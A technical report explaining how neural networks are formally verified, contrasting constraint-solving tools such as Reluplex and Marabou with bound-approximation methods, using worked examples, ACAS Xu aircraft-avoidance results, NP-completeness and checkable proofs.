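# Constraint-satisfaction and approximation-based verification of neural networks, alone and in closed loops

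## What is being verified, and the two ways of doing it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network has a stated property on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because each test covers one input, and most networks take lists of real numbers as inputs, so even a very long series of tests leaves nearly all of them untried. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces proofs about ordinary programs to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. The earliest encoding of a neural network as constraints that it records is Pulina and Tacchella's, from 2010. In 2017, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) still described existing tools as limited to very small networks, for instance one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The tool it introduced handled networks of 300 units that choose manoeuvres for unmanned aircraft.

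Verifiers prove a property in one of two ways. A constraint-satisfaction method encodes a violation of the property as equations and inequalities, then searches for an input that satisfies them. If there is none, the property holds. An approximation-based method computes a set that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce, then checks that the whole set is acceptable. Both methods have had success on standalone networks but have difficulty when the network controls a physical system, because each output then changes the next input.

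### The network and the query

The networks in question are feed-forward: data passes through a sequence of layers once, with no loops. Each layer first takes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, a step that this literature loosely calls linear, and then applies an activation function to each of the resulting numbers. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

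z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

where W_i is a table of weights, b_i a list of constants and σ the activation function. The commonest choice for σ in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the function max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive, and then passes z on unchanged. It is inactive when z is negative, and then outputs 0. The last layer usually leaves the activation out.

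If we fix which ReLUs are active and which are inactive, the whole network becomes a single linear function. Different inputs give different activation patterns, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear. A network with n ReLUs can have as many as 2^n patterns, and most of the difficulty of verification comes from that number.

A network small enough to work through by hand will serve throughout as Example A. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and it computes

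h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. It is true because the outputs fill exactly the interval from 0 to 2. The input (1, 1), for example, gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, so y = 2.

A query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs that satisfy the required property. Liu and colleagues write the claim to be verified as "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y". In Example A, X is a square and Y is the set of all numbers up to 2.5.

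Requirements for real networks start out vaguer than that. Nobody can write a formula for "recognises cats correctly", so, as Albarghouthi explains, people prove particular desirable properties of networks rather than overall correctness. *Reluplex* shows how a requirement becomes a query, using 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles that fix its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

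Suppose we want the system never to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on. Katz and colleagues define "head-on" as a set of ranges. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about three and a half degrees) of dead ahead, its heading is almost exactly opposite, and the two aircraft are flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. These ranges are the input set, and the output property is that the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest of the five. A violation is an input within the ranges that satisfies four linear inequalities, each requiring the score for clear of conflict to be less than or equal to one of the other four scores (so a tie counts as a violation).

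The translation loses part of the original wish. At 1,900 feet the query no longer applies, so a proof of it gives no assurance there, although the wish plainly covered that case too. Another property from the same set is that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Its ranges include every angle and every distance up to 60,760 feet. This query is closer to the wish, but it turned out to be far harder to prove. Choosing the ranges requires knowledge of aircraft. Albarghouthi is among those who think that specification, or finding the right question, is harder than verification.

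A counterexample is an input in X whose output breaks the property. Katz and colleagues found one for one of the aircraft queries. When vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat "weak left" or report clear of conflict, but on this input it did neither. Simulations had already suggested the fault, and the counterexample gave the developers a concrete case and a reason to retrain the network.

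### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts, with a proof when the property is true and a refutation when it is false.

Usage varies slightly. Liu and colleagues list termination as a separate requirement, and require that a complete solver never return "unknown" and return "violated" only when the property really is violated. They include the second condition because some solvers report a violation whenever their approximation extends outside the acceptable set. Anyone reading such a tool's output needs to know whether "violated" means a real violation or only that the approximation extends outside the set.

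Nobody in formal methods proposes giving up soundness. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) explain what verification tools for general software give up instead. By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, so each must give up full automation, generality, or completeness. A tool that gives up completeness will sometimes raise a false alarm about a correct program. ReLU networks, however, have no loops and only finitely many linear pieces, so a fully automatic method can be both sound and complete for them, though completeness makes it slower.

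Soundness also applies only to a mathematical model of the network. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point or integer arithmetic and rounds at every step. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* cites work by Jia and Rinard in which networks proved robust over the reals were not robust at the level of bits. Urban and Miné accept soundness for an idealised model if the tool makes this limitation explicit.

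### What each family computes, and what its answers mean

A constraint-satisfaction method combines the constraints that the input lies in X, that every unit of the network computes what it should, and that the output lies outside Y. For a ReLU with input v and output w, the constraint is that w = v if v > 0, and w = 0 if v ≤ 0. Each unit and each connection adds a small formula, so the total size is proportional to the size of the network. The combined constraints then go to a general solver or to one built for this purpose, such as Reluplex, the standard example.

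If the constraints have no solution, then no input in X leads to an output outside Y, and the property is proved. If they have a solution, the solver returns values for all the variables. The values of the input variables are the counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on them. Solvers print SAT (satisfiable) when there is a solution and UNSAT when there is none. These labels often confuse newcomers, because the constraints describe a violation and SAT therefore means that the property fails.

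An approximation-based method starts from the whole set X, represented as a simple shape such as a box, rather than searching for a particular input. It pushes the shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it wherever the exact result would be too complicated to keep. DeepPoly, the standard example, keeps a pair of linear bounds for each unit instead of a box. The result is a set S that contains every output the network can produce from X, and usually some that it cannot. If S lies inside Y, so do all the true outputs, and the property is proven.

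If S is not contained in Y, the result is inconclusive. The part of S outside Y may contain real outputs, in which case the property is false, or it may contain only points that the enlargement added. An example adapted from Albarghouthi shows where such points come from. The pairs (x, x) with x between 0 and 1 form a diagonal line, and the smallest box around that line is the whole unit square. The difference between the two coordinates is always 0 on the line, but it can be anything from −1 to 1 in the square. The box does not preserve the fact that the coordinates are equal, so it cannot be used to prove a property that depends on their being equal. Methods in this family therefore answer either "proven" or "inconclusive", and an inconclusive run returns no input that anyone could test.

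Many current tools mix the families, using cheap bounds to cut down an exact search.

### Other ways to divide the field

This report separates constraint-based from approximation-based verification, following Albarghouthi's textbook, which covers them in separate parts and calls the second kind "abstraction-based". Albarghouthi mentions that the literature also calls the first kind "complete" and the second "approximate".

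Liu and colleagues instead sort methods by technique into reachability (working out layer by layer what the network can produce), optimisation and search, with combined classes for search plus reachability and search plus optimisation. Reluplex belongs to search plus optimisation, and the abstract-interpretation tools Ai2 and ERAN belong to reachability. Urban and Miné find that most of the methods they review use SMT solving (deciding whether a logical formula over, say, linear arithmetic has a solution), optimisation or abstract interpretation. A more recent overview by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, gives nearly the same list and adds reachability techniques from control theory.

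These schemes differ mostly in how finely they divide the methods. The pair of names that Albarghouthi reports is more misleading, because it suggests that using constraints and being complete are the same thing. A method can have either property without the other.

A method can propagate sets exactly, without enlarging them. When an interval from −1 to 1 meets a ReLU, the method cuts it at zero. The negative half becomes the single point 0, the positive half stays as it is, and the method propagates both pieces separately. In higher dimensions the pieces are polytopes, regions with flat sides, and a linear map or a fixed ReLU pattern turns a polytope into another polytope. The method ends with a list of pieces whose union is exactly the set of possible outputs. If any piece extends outside Y, some real input produces an output outside Y, so the method can always decide whether the property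 holds. It is therefore complete, even though it doesn't use a solver to search for a violating input. ExactReach, which Liu and colleagues place under reachability next to the approximate Ai2, works this way. Each cut can double the number of pieces.

Conversely, constraints can be inexact. The sigmoid, an older activation function with a smooth S-shaped curve, involves an exponential, which linear constraints cannot express. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* therefore encloses the curve in a few rectangles. For an input between 0 and 1, for instance, the constraint allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. Suppose the property is that inputs between 0.1 and 0.2 give an output of at most 0.6. This is true, since the sigmoid of 0.2 is about 0.55. Yet the solver will find a spurious solution, such as input 0.1 and output 0.7, that satisfies every constraint but that the network cannot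 produce. Under this encoding, finding no solution still proves the property, but finding one is inconclusive. Completeness thus depends on whether the method represents the network exactly, whichever family it belongs to.

### Why the problem is NP-complete, and what follows

No exact method can be fast on every query unless a widely held conjecture of computer science is wrong. Katz and colleagues argue in an appendix that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a counterexample, meaning an input that meets given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. NP-complete means that a proposed solution is quick to check, here by running the input through the network and looking at the output, and that every other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into this one. A fast general method for this problem would therefore be a fast method for all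 of them, including thousands of scheduling and routing problems for which people have sought one for decades without success.

The translation starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has on-off variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find a setting that makes every clause true. Write on as 1 and off as 0. Then a single ReLU computes the truth of that clause:

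1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 or more, the ReLU outputs 0, and the result is 1. Otherwise the result is 0. The network has one such unit for each of the m clauses and adds up their outputs, so the total reaches m only if every clause is true. The property "the total stays below m" is therefore false exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and a verifier that decides the property also decides whether the puzzle can be solved.

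Network inputs are real numbers, and nothing yet stops a variable from taking the value 0.5. To rule this out, Katz and colleagues add a gadget to each input, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and require its output to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this does not work, because at x = 0.5 both terms are zero and the requirement is met. Their conclusion still holds if the gadget is replaced with x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so requiring it to equal 0 leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

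This result applies to every complete method, including exact set propagation. It also gives a lasting reason to use approximation. Again assuming the conjecture, a sound method that always finishes quickly must fail to prove some true properties, because otherwise it would solve 3-SAT quickly. Approximation-based methods leave some true properties unproved in exchange for predictable running times.

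NP-completeness describes the worst case, though, and the proof uses networks built to encode logic problems. Trained networks may be much easier to verify. If a ReLU is active on the whole input set, or inactive on all of it, the verifier can replace it with a linear formula and ignore the other case. If this holds for every ReLU, the problem becomes a linear program, for which fast algorithms exist. The difficulty therefore depends on how many ReLUs are active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others, and this number can be far smaller than the size of the network.

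The aircraft networks partly confirm this. Each has 300 ReLUs, so the number of possible on-off patterns has 91 digits. To prove the head-on property on 42 networks, Reluplex split a ReLU into its two cases 52,080 times, or about 1,240 times per network. It ran out of time on the property covering nearly every distance and angle, which Katz and colleagues tried on only one network. A third query, a bound on one score when the intruder is distant and slow, took about 110 hours over 41 networks and timed out on four more. Reluplex was a proof-of-concept program from 2017, so the hours mean little today. The differences between queries on networks of identical size matter more, because they show that neither the worst-case theorem nor the number of units predicts how long a given query will take.

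### When the output comes back as input

All the queries so far concern one pass through a network. The head-on property, for example, covers the advice at one instant. Katz and colleagues leave to future work the separate question of whether two aircraft stay apart when one of them follows such advice second after second.

That question is about a closed loop, a system in which the network's output changes the state that the network next receives as input. The plant is the part that the network controls, described by its equations of motion. If x is the current state, the network computes a control u = f(x), the plant moves to a new state x' = g(x, u), and the cycle repeats from x'. The property is now about the plant's states, for example that the distance between two aircraft never falls below 500 feet, and the input set becomes a set of permitted starting states. A proof also needs a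 horizon, the number of control steps or the length of time that it covers, and the proof doesn't show that the property holds after that.

Researchers have tended to treat closed-loop verification as a separate subject. Liu and colleagues leave it out of their survey. Farrell and colleagues point to one competition, VNN-COMP, for networks alone, and to a separate category of another, ARCH-COMP, for networks that act as controllers. One reason for the separation is that many plants involve products of variables, or sines and cosines, and the reassuring results for ReLU networks do not extend to them. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, the best known algorithms for polynomial constraints take doubly exponential time in the worst case. With functions such as the exponential and the cosine, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every instance.

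Example B avoids all that by having a linear plant. The state is a single number x, and the loop is

x' = x + 0.5u, with u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

The controller is a network with two ReLUs. Only the second is active when x is positive, and only the first when x is negative. In both cases u equals −x, so the new state is x − 0.5x, half of the old one. Starting from x = 1, the state goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125.

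## Deciding a query by constraint solving: Reluplex

Reluplex searches for a counterexample to a query until it finds one or has ruled out every place where one could be. The name is short for "ReLU with simplex". The simplex method is a standard algorithm from the 1940s for systems of linear constraints, and Reluplex extends it to handle ReLUs.

### Writing the query as constraints

The encoding starts by negating the property, because the solver searches for a violation. In Example A the property is y ≤ 2.5, so its negation is y > 2.5. The basic simplex method doesn't support strict inequalities, so the encoding uses y ≥ 2.5 instead. Refuting this slightly wider constraint proves that y < 2.5, which implies the property.

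Each ReLU then becomes a pair of variables, b for the value before activation and f for the value after it. The weighted sums become equations that link the f's of one layer to the b's of the next. For Example A this gives three equations,

b1 = x1 + x2, b2 = x1 − x2, y = f1 + f2,

two ReLU constraints,

f1 = ReLU(b1), f2 = ReLU(b2),

and the bounds −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5. Only the two ReLU constraints are not linear.

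A solution must satisfy all the constraints at once. This suits the head-on property of the aircraft networks, which is violated when four inequalities all hold. Other properties are violated when any one of several inequalities holds. For instance, a network that must advise a strong right turn fails if any of the other four scores is lower than the score for that turn. One can pose a separate query for each inequality or build the alternatives into the network. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds them into the network. To encode "y2 > y1 or y2 > y3", it adds two units, t1 = ReLU(y2 − y1) and t2 = ReLU(y2 − y3), and a new output z = t1 + t2. Neither unit can be negative, so z is positive exactly when at least one of the inequalities holds.

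### The simplex method

Without its ReLU constraints, the query would be a set of linear equations with a lower and an upper bound for each variable (some of them infinite). The simplex method either finds values that satisfy all the equations and bounds or shows that none exist. People mostly use it to optimise some quantity as well, but Reluplex only uses it to search for a solution.

The method keeps the equations in a tableau, a list in which each equation has one variable, called basic, alone on its left-hand side. The variables on the right-hand sides are called non-basic. To set up the tableau, the method gives each equation an extra variable that measures the gap between its two sides. For y = f1 + f2, the extra variable is a = y − f1 − f2. Its lower and upper bounds are both 0, so the original equation holds exactly when a is within its bounds. Every variable starts at 0. The values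 always satisfy the equations in the tableau, but some may lie outside their bounds, and the method repairs these one at a time.

The method can repair a non-basic variable directly, by setting it to a value within its bounds and recomputing the basic variables that depend on it. This is called an update. A basic variable's value is determined by its row, so the method must first swap it with a non-basic variable from that row. To make this swap, called a pivot, the method solves the row for the non-basic variable and substitutes the result into all the other rows. It pivots only with a variable that has slack, meaning room within its own bounds to move in the direction the repair requires.

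Sometimes no variable in the row has slack. Suppose a row reads y = 2·x1, where y must be at least 2.5 and x1 is already at its upper bound of 1. Then y is 2 and cannot rise to 2.5, so the method stops and reports that the constraints have no solution. This row alone justifies the answer, because pivots only scale and add equations, which does not change the values that satisfy the tableau.

### What Reluplex adds

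Splitting every ReLU into its two linear cases leaves up to 2^n linear problems for n ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues found that general-purpose solvers scaled this badly in practice. Reluplex instead lets the two variables representing a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU relation, just as simplex lets a variable temporarily lie outside its bounds.

Once all variables are within their bounds, Reluplex looks for a violated pair and repairs it. If b is 0 and f is 0.5, it can lower f to 0 or raise b to 0.5. It updates whichever of the two is non-basic, and if both are basic it pivots first. The repair may push another variable out of bounds, and the simplex steps that fix that variable may break another pair or the same pair again.

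These repairs could go on forever, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits the problem into two cases when the count reaches a threshold. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five because that worked well in their trials. In one case the ReLU is active, with b ≥ 0 and f = b, and in the other it is inactive, with b ≤ 0 and f = 0. Both cases use only linear constraints for the pair. There are finitely many pairs, and simplex always terminates if it chooses its pivots by a suitable rule, so the search terminates too. In the worst case Reluplex splits on every ReLU, but the hope is that most pairs can be satisfied without a split or have no bearing on the property.

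If Reluplex reports a solution, direct inspection confirms that the values satisfy every constraint. If it reports that there is none, that answer is correct because no step discards a solution. Updates and pivots do not change the set of solutions. A split creates one subproblem with b at least 0 and another with b at most 0, and every solution belongs to at least one of them. So if every subproblem fails, the original query has no solution.

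### A search that needs no split

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network with one input x and two ReLUs:

b1 = x, b2 = −x, y = f1 + f2.

The Reluplex paper describes its example network's output as always identical to the input, but the printed equations compute the absolute value of the input x, which equals x only when x is not negative. The error does not affect the example, because the query restricts x to values between 0 and 1. The query asks whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1.

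| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Set y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f1 + f2 |
| Pivot, raise f1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f1 ≠ ReLU(b1) |
| Set b1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b1 ≠ x |
| Pivot, raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b2 ≠ −x |
| Pivot, lower b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

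The repairs proceed backwards from the output to the input, and each fixes a violation that the previous one caused. At the end, b2 is −0.5, so its ReLU is 0, which already matches f2. Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5, y = 0.5 without any case splits.

The repairs happened in a fortunate order here, and the threshold exists for cases where they do not. If the search had raised f2 instead of f1, the next repairs would have required x = −0.5, which the query forbids, and the pair would have stayed broken until another repair or a split allowed it to be fixed.

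### Refuting Example A

Example A has no counterexample, so no series of repairs can succeed, and the search must rule out every case. The two ReLUs give four cases, and in each one the output is a linear function of the inputs.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Output y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
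| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

None of these reaches 2.5. All four linear problems are therefore without a solution, and the property is proven.

A solver that tracks bounds on its variables can avoid splitting into even these four cases. It derives the bounds from the equations in the tableau. If b1 = x1 + x2 and both inputs lie between −1 and 1, then b1 lies between −2 and 2. The first ReLU's output, f1, therefore lies between 0 and 2, and so does the second's, f2. The equation y = f1 + f2 can be rearranged as f1 = y − f2. A counterexample needs y to be at least 2.5, and f2 is at most 2, so f1 must be at least 0.5, which means the first ReLU is active. By the same reasoning, the second is active too. The only case left is y = 2·x1, which cannot exceed 2, so there is no counterexample.

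This technique is called bound tightening. Before it starts, both ReLUs in Example A are unstable, meaning their known input bounds allow both states. Tightening determines their states by using the constraint y ≥ 2.5. The same interval arithmetic run only forwards from the inputs gives y ≤ 4, which does not rule out y ≥ 2.5.

Tightening takes time, so general-purpose simplex programs do little of it. Reluplex tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and those of the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues found this worthwhile because, on the aircraft networks, Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs, and tightening resolved the rest without splitting.

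Tightened bounds can also show that the current subproblem has no solution, which happens when a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. Reluplex then goes back to an earlier split, and it can undo several splits at once. Suppose that after eight nested splits it finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. The sixth, seventh and eighth splits were irrelevant, and trying their other branches would only reproduce the contradiction, so Reluplex undoes all three together. Solvers for logical formulas have long used this technique, called conflict analysis.

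### The aircraft networks in 2017

The collision-avoidance system behind the ACAS Xu networks originally looked up its advice in a table. The table takes more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that could replace it take less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Earlier certification work had relied on tests that included 1.5 million simulated encounters.

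Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, using two of the networks and a four-hour time limit. Each query was a test of whether a certain output could reach a certain value.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
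| CVC4 | 0 | |
| Z3 | 0 | |

Gurobi solves linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. According to its logs, it finished quickly when it needed no case split and timed out otherwise. The other four competitors are SMT solvers, and Katz and colleagues attribute these solvers' results to slow exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. All eight queries have solutions, so the comparison measures how fast each program finds a counterexample, not how fast it proves that none exists.

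The harder queries came from requirements on the aircraft system. The largest was property 1, the bound on one score that took about 110 hours, and Reluplex made 1,522,384 case splits to prove it on 41 networks. It also settled these requirements:

| Requirement | Networks | Outcome | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 35 violated, 1 proven | 23 | 372,903 |
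| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proven | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| Near intruder on the left: "strong right" | 1 | proven | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| Near intruder, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proven | 28 | 227,002 |
| Intruder at 12,000 to 62,000 feet: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proven | 50 | 548,496 |
| Intruder at 36,000 to 60,760 feet: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proven | 5.5 | 88,520 |

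The 35 violations were due to a fault in the requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn advisory they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The developers judged this behaviour acceptable.

The claim that Reluplex avoids most case analysis depends more on how deeply splits are nested than on how many there are. The maximum depth, averaged over the networks tested, ranged from 21 to 69 depending on the property, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network. However, four of the proofs in the table cover only one of the 45 networks, so the experiment shows that such proofs were possible but falls well short of verifying the whole system.

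Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input change the network's advice. They call a network δ-locally robust at an input if the same advice keeps the lowest score when each coordinate of the input changes by at most δ. They tested one network at five arbitrary inputs, using five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. At one input, Reluplex found counterexamples for δ = 0.05 and above, each within four minutes, and proved robustness for 0.025 in about ten minutes. At another, it proved robustness for every δ, but the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to just over four hours at 0.1. A larger neighbourhood leaves more ReLUs unstable, and Reluplex has to close every branch to prove robustness, whereas it can stop at the first counterexample it finds.

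Repeated queries can narrow down the largest safe δ at a given input, which for one of the five inputs lies between 0.025 and 0.05. Each result holds only for the input tested. A global version of the property requires that nearby inputs never give outputs that differ by more than a given amount. Checking it takes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and must cover the whole input range. Reluplex could prove it only on small networks.

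### ReLUs as whole-number variables

To pose the queries to Gurobi, Katz and colleagues had to describe a ReLU without any "if". The standard device is a variable s that may only be 0 or 1, together with a constant M that is larger than any value the ReLU can meet. In a slightly more compact form than theirs, the constraints are

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ M·s, f ≤ b + M·(1 − s).

When s is 1, the ReLU is active. The last constraint becomes f ≤ b, which together with f ≥ b forces f = b, and the third constraint, f ≤ M, has no effect because M is so large. When s is 0, the ReLU is inactive. The third constraint forces f = 0, f ≥ b then requires b ≤ 0, and the last constraint has no effect. The encoding is therefore exact, and a solver that handles it correctly is sound and complete.

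A mixed-integer solver's speed depends heavily on M. The solver begins by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the query into an easier linear problem with looser constraints, called a relaxation. If the relaxation has no solution, the solver can abandon the whole branch, and a tighter relaxation lets it do so earlier. If the relaxation has a solution, the solver picks a ReLU, fixes its s at 0 and then at 1, and tries again.

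Adding the two constraints that contain M shows how much the relaxation permits:

2f ≤ b + M, and therefore f ≤ (b + M)/2.

In Example A neither b1 nor b2 can exceed 2 in absolute value, so M = 2 is large enough. Adding the upper bounds on the two ReLUs gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. That is above 2.5, so the solver must split. If the first ReLU is inactive, y = f2, which is at most (2 + 2)/2 = 2, so that branch closes. Only the other branch needs a second split, which makes three cases in all.

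Now let M be 1,000. The constraints describe the same network, but the relaxation allows y to reach 1,001. With the first ReLU inactive, it still allows y to reach 501, so this branch needs a second split too. The solver has to visit all four cases, as many as it would without the relaxation. In a network with fifty unstable ReLUs, a relaxation that never closes a branch early leaves 2^50 cases.

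The solution is to compute bounds for each ReLU before encoding it. If b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the two constraints become f ≤ u·s and f ≤ b − l·(1 − s), with no arbitrary constant. A ReLU whose bounds do not straddle 0 needs no s. A huge M can also cause numerical errors, because solvers accept values of s very slightly off 0 or 1. If M is a million and the solver tolerates an error of one part in 100,000, then b and f can differ by 10 in a ReLU that counts as active.

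Katz and colleagues describe their M only as a very large positive constant. Gurobi may tighten such constants automatically before solving, but the encoding probably contributed to its failures in 2017. Those failures are weak evidence against mixed-integer solving itself, and the developers of Reluplex's successor later added Gurobi as an optional engine.

### Marabou

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a complete rewrite with its own simplex engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that still searches by delaying case splits as long as possible, but replaces the central step.

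Marabou's default procedure, DeepSoI, now reduces the combined error of all the ReLU pairs, whereas Reluplex repairs one pair at a time without considering the effect on the others. Once f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b hold, a pair is correct if f equals either 0 or b, so DeepSoI measures its error as the smaller of f and f − b. It adds up these errors and tries to bring the total down to 0 within a relaxation of the network, choosing some of its moves at random. If the total reaches 0, every ReLU is correct and the search has found a solution. If the total stops falling before it reaches 0, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the most influence on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the pair-by-pair procedure that Marabou previously used.

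The other large change is in how bounds are tightened. Reluplex tightened them one equation at a time. Marabou 2.0 also runs an analysis, by default DeepPoly, that propagates bounds through the whole network whenever the search reaches a new point. The search uses the tighter bounds to fix ReLUs as active or inactive that would otherwise need a split, and each split narrows the ranges from which the next analysis starts. In Gurobi mode, Marabou first computes bounds, then encodes the query as a mixed-integer problem and passes it to Gurobi.

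Some of the gain comes from engineering. Earlier versions of Marabou made a ReLU active by adding the equation f = b, which forced the simplex engine to rebuild its tableau. Marabou 2.0 introduces an extra variable for f − b at the outset, with a lower bound of 0, so it can make the ReLU active just by lowering that variable's upper bound to 0. This change alone cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. Marabou can also divide a query among several processors. It splits the input ranges if the network has ten inputs or fewer, and splits on ReLUs otherwise.

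Wu and colleagues compared the new version of Marabou with an early one on 745 queries from four applications, with a limit of one hour and one processor core per query. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263, and its typical peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. The queries came from projects that had already used Marabou, so they may favor it. The 2023 edition of the verification competition VNN-COMP is a better check. Marabou came second overall and first among the tools that ran without graphics processors.

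Elboher and colleagues shrink the network before running Marabou. They merge units so that the small network's output is never below the original's. Suppose two units compute ReLU(2a + b) and ReLU(a + 3b) from inputs a and b that cannot be negative, and the next layer adds them. A single unit that computes ReLU(2a + 3b), counted twice, always gives at least as much. So if the small network never exceeds a limit, the original doesn't either. If Marabou finds a violation, they run the same input through the original network. If the original behaves correctly there, the counterexample is spurious, and they undo some of the merging and try again. The method is still exact, because undoing every merge gives back a network equivalent to the original. In most of their tests on the aircraft networks, it was significantly faster than Marabou on its own.

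### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

The proof that Reluplex is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but the program uses floating point because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Rounding errors can build up, since a large network can need millions of pivots, each of which multiplies and divides throughout the tableau. Reluplex checks for this every 5,000 pivots by putting the current values back into the original equations. If the total error exceeds one millionth, it recomputes the tableau from the original by a shorter series of pivots. Most of the 2017 experiments needed at most two recomputations. Katz and colleagues state that the safeguard increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

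Rounding errors are dangerous only when they make a solver wrongly report that no counterexample exists, because a false property is then accepted as proven and the solver returns no input to check. If they produce a false counterexample instead, running the network on it reveals the mistake.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, changed Marabou so that it writes a proof whenever it finds that a query has no solution. A separate, much simpler program checks the proof. The method uses the Farkas lemma, a classical result that a set of linear equations with bounds on the variables has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of the equations cannot be satisfied within the bounds. The list of weights is therefore a proof that the set has no solution.

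Example A shows what such a proof looks like. Write its equations with 0 on the right, and add the two that hold when both ReLUs are active:

- E1: b1 − x1 − x2 = 0
- E2: b2 − x1 + x2 = 0
- E3: y − f1 − f2 = 0
- E4: f1 − b1 = 0 (first ReLU active)
- E5: f2 − b2 = 0 (second ReLU active)

Adding the equations with a weight of 1 each gives y − 2·x1 = 0. But y is at least 2.5 and x1 is at most 1, so y − 2·x1 is at least 0.5 and cannot be 0. In the other cases, a ReLU is inactive, its f is 0, and its activation equation is missing.

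| Case | Equations to add | Sum | Smallest left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | E1 to E5 | y − 2·x1 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the first active | E1, E3, E4 | y − f2 − x1 − x2 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the second active | E2, E3, E5 | y − f1 − x1 + x2 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither active | E3 | y − f1 − f2 = 0 | 2.5 |

The complete proof is a tree in which each fork is a case split and each leaf holds the weights that refute its case. The checker confirms that every fork covers both states of a ReLU in the query and computes the weighted sum at every leaf. It needs no division, so it is less prone to rounding errors than the solver.

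Marabou can produce the weights with little extra computation. When simplex fails on a row such as y = 2·x1, that row is already a weighted sum of the original equations, so Marabou only has to record the weights. For tightened bounds, it keeps one list of weights for each current bound and overwrites it when the bound improves, so memory use does not grow with the number of improvements. Some deductions about ReLUs are not weighted sums of equations, such as the step from b2 ≤ 2 to f2 ≤ 2. The proof records these as lemmas, each with the name of the rule that justifies it, and the checker accepts only rules from an agreed list. With the lemma f2 ≤ 2, equation E3 alone rules out every case in which the first ReLU is inactive, so the tree needs three leaves instead of four.

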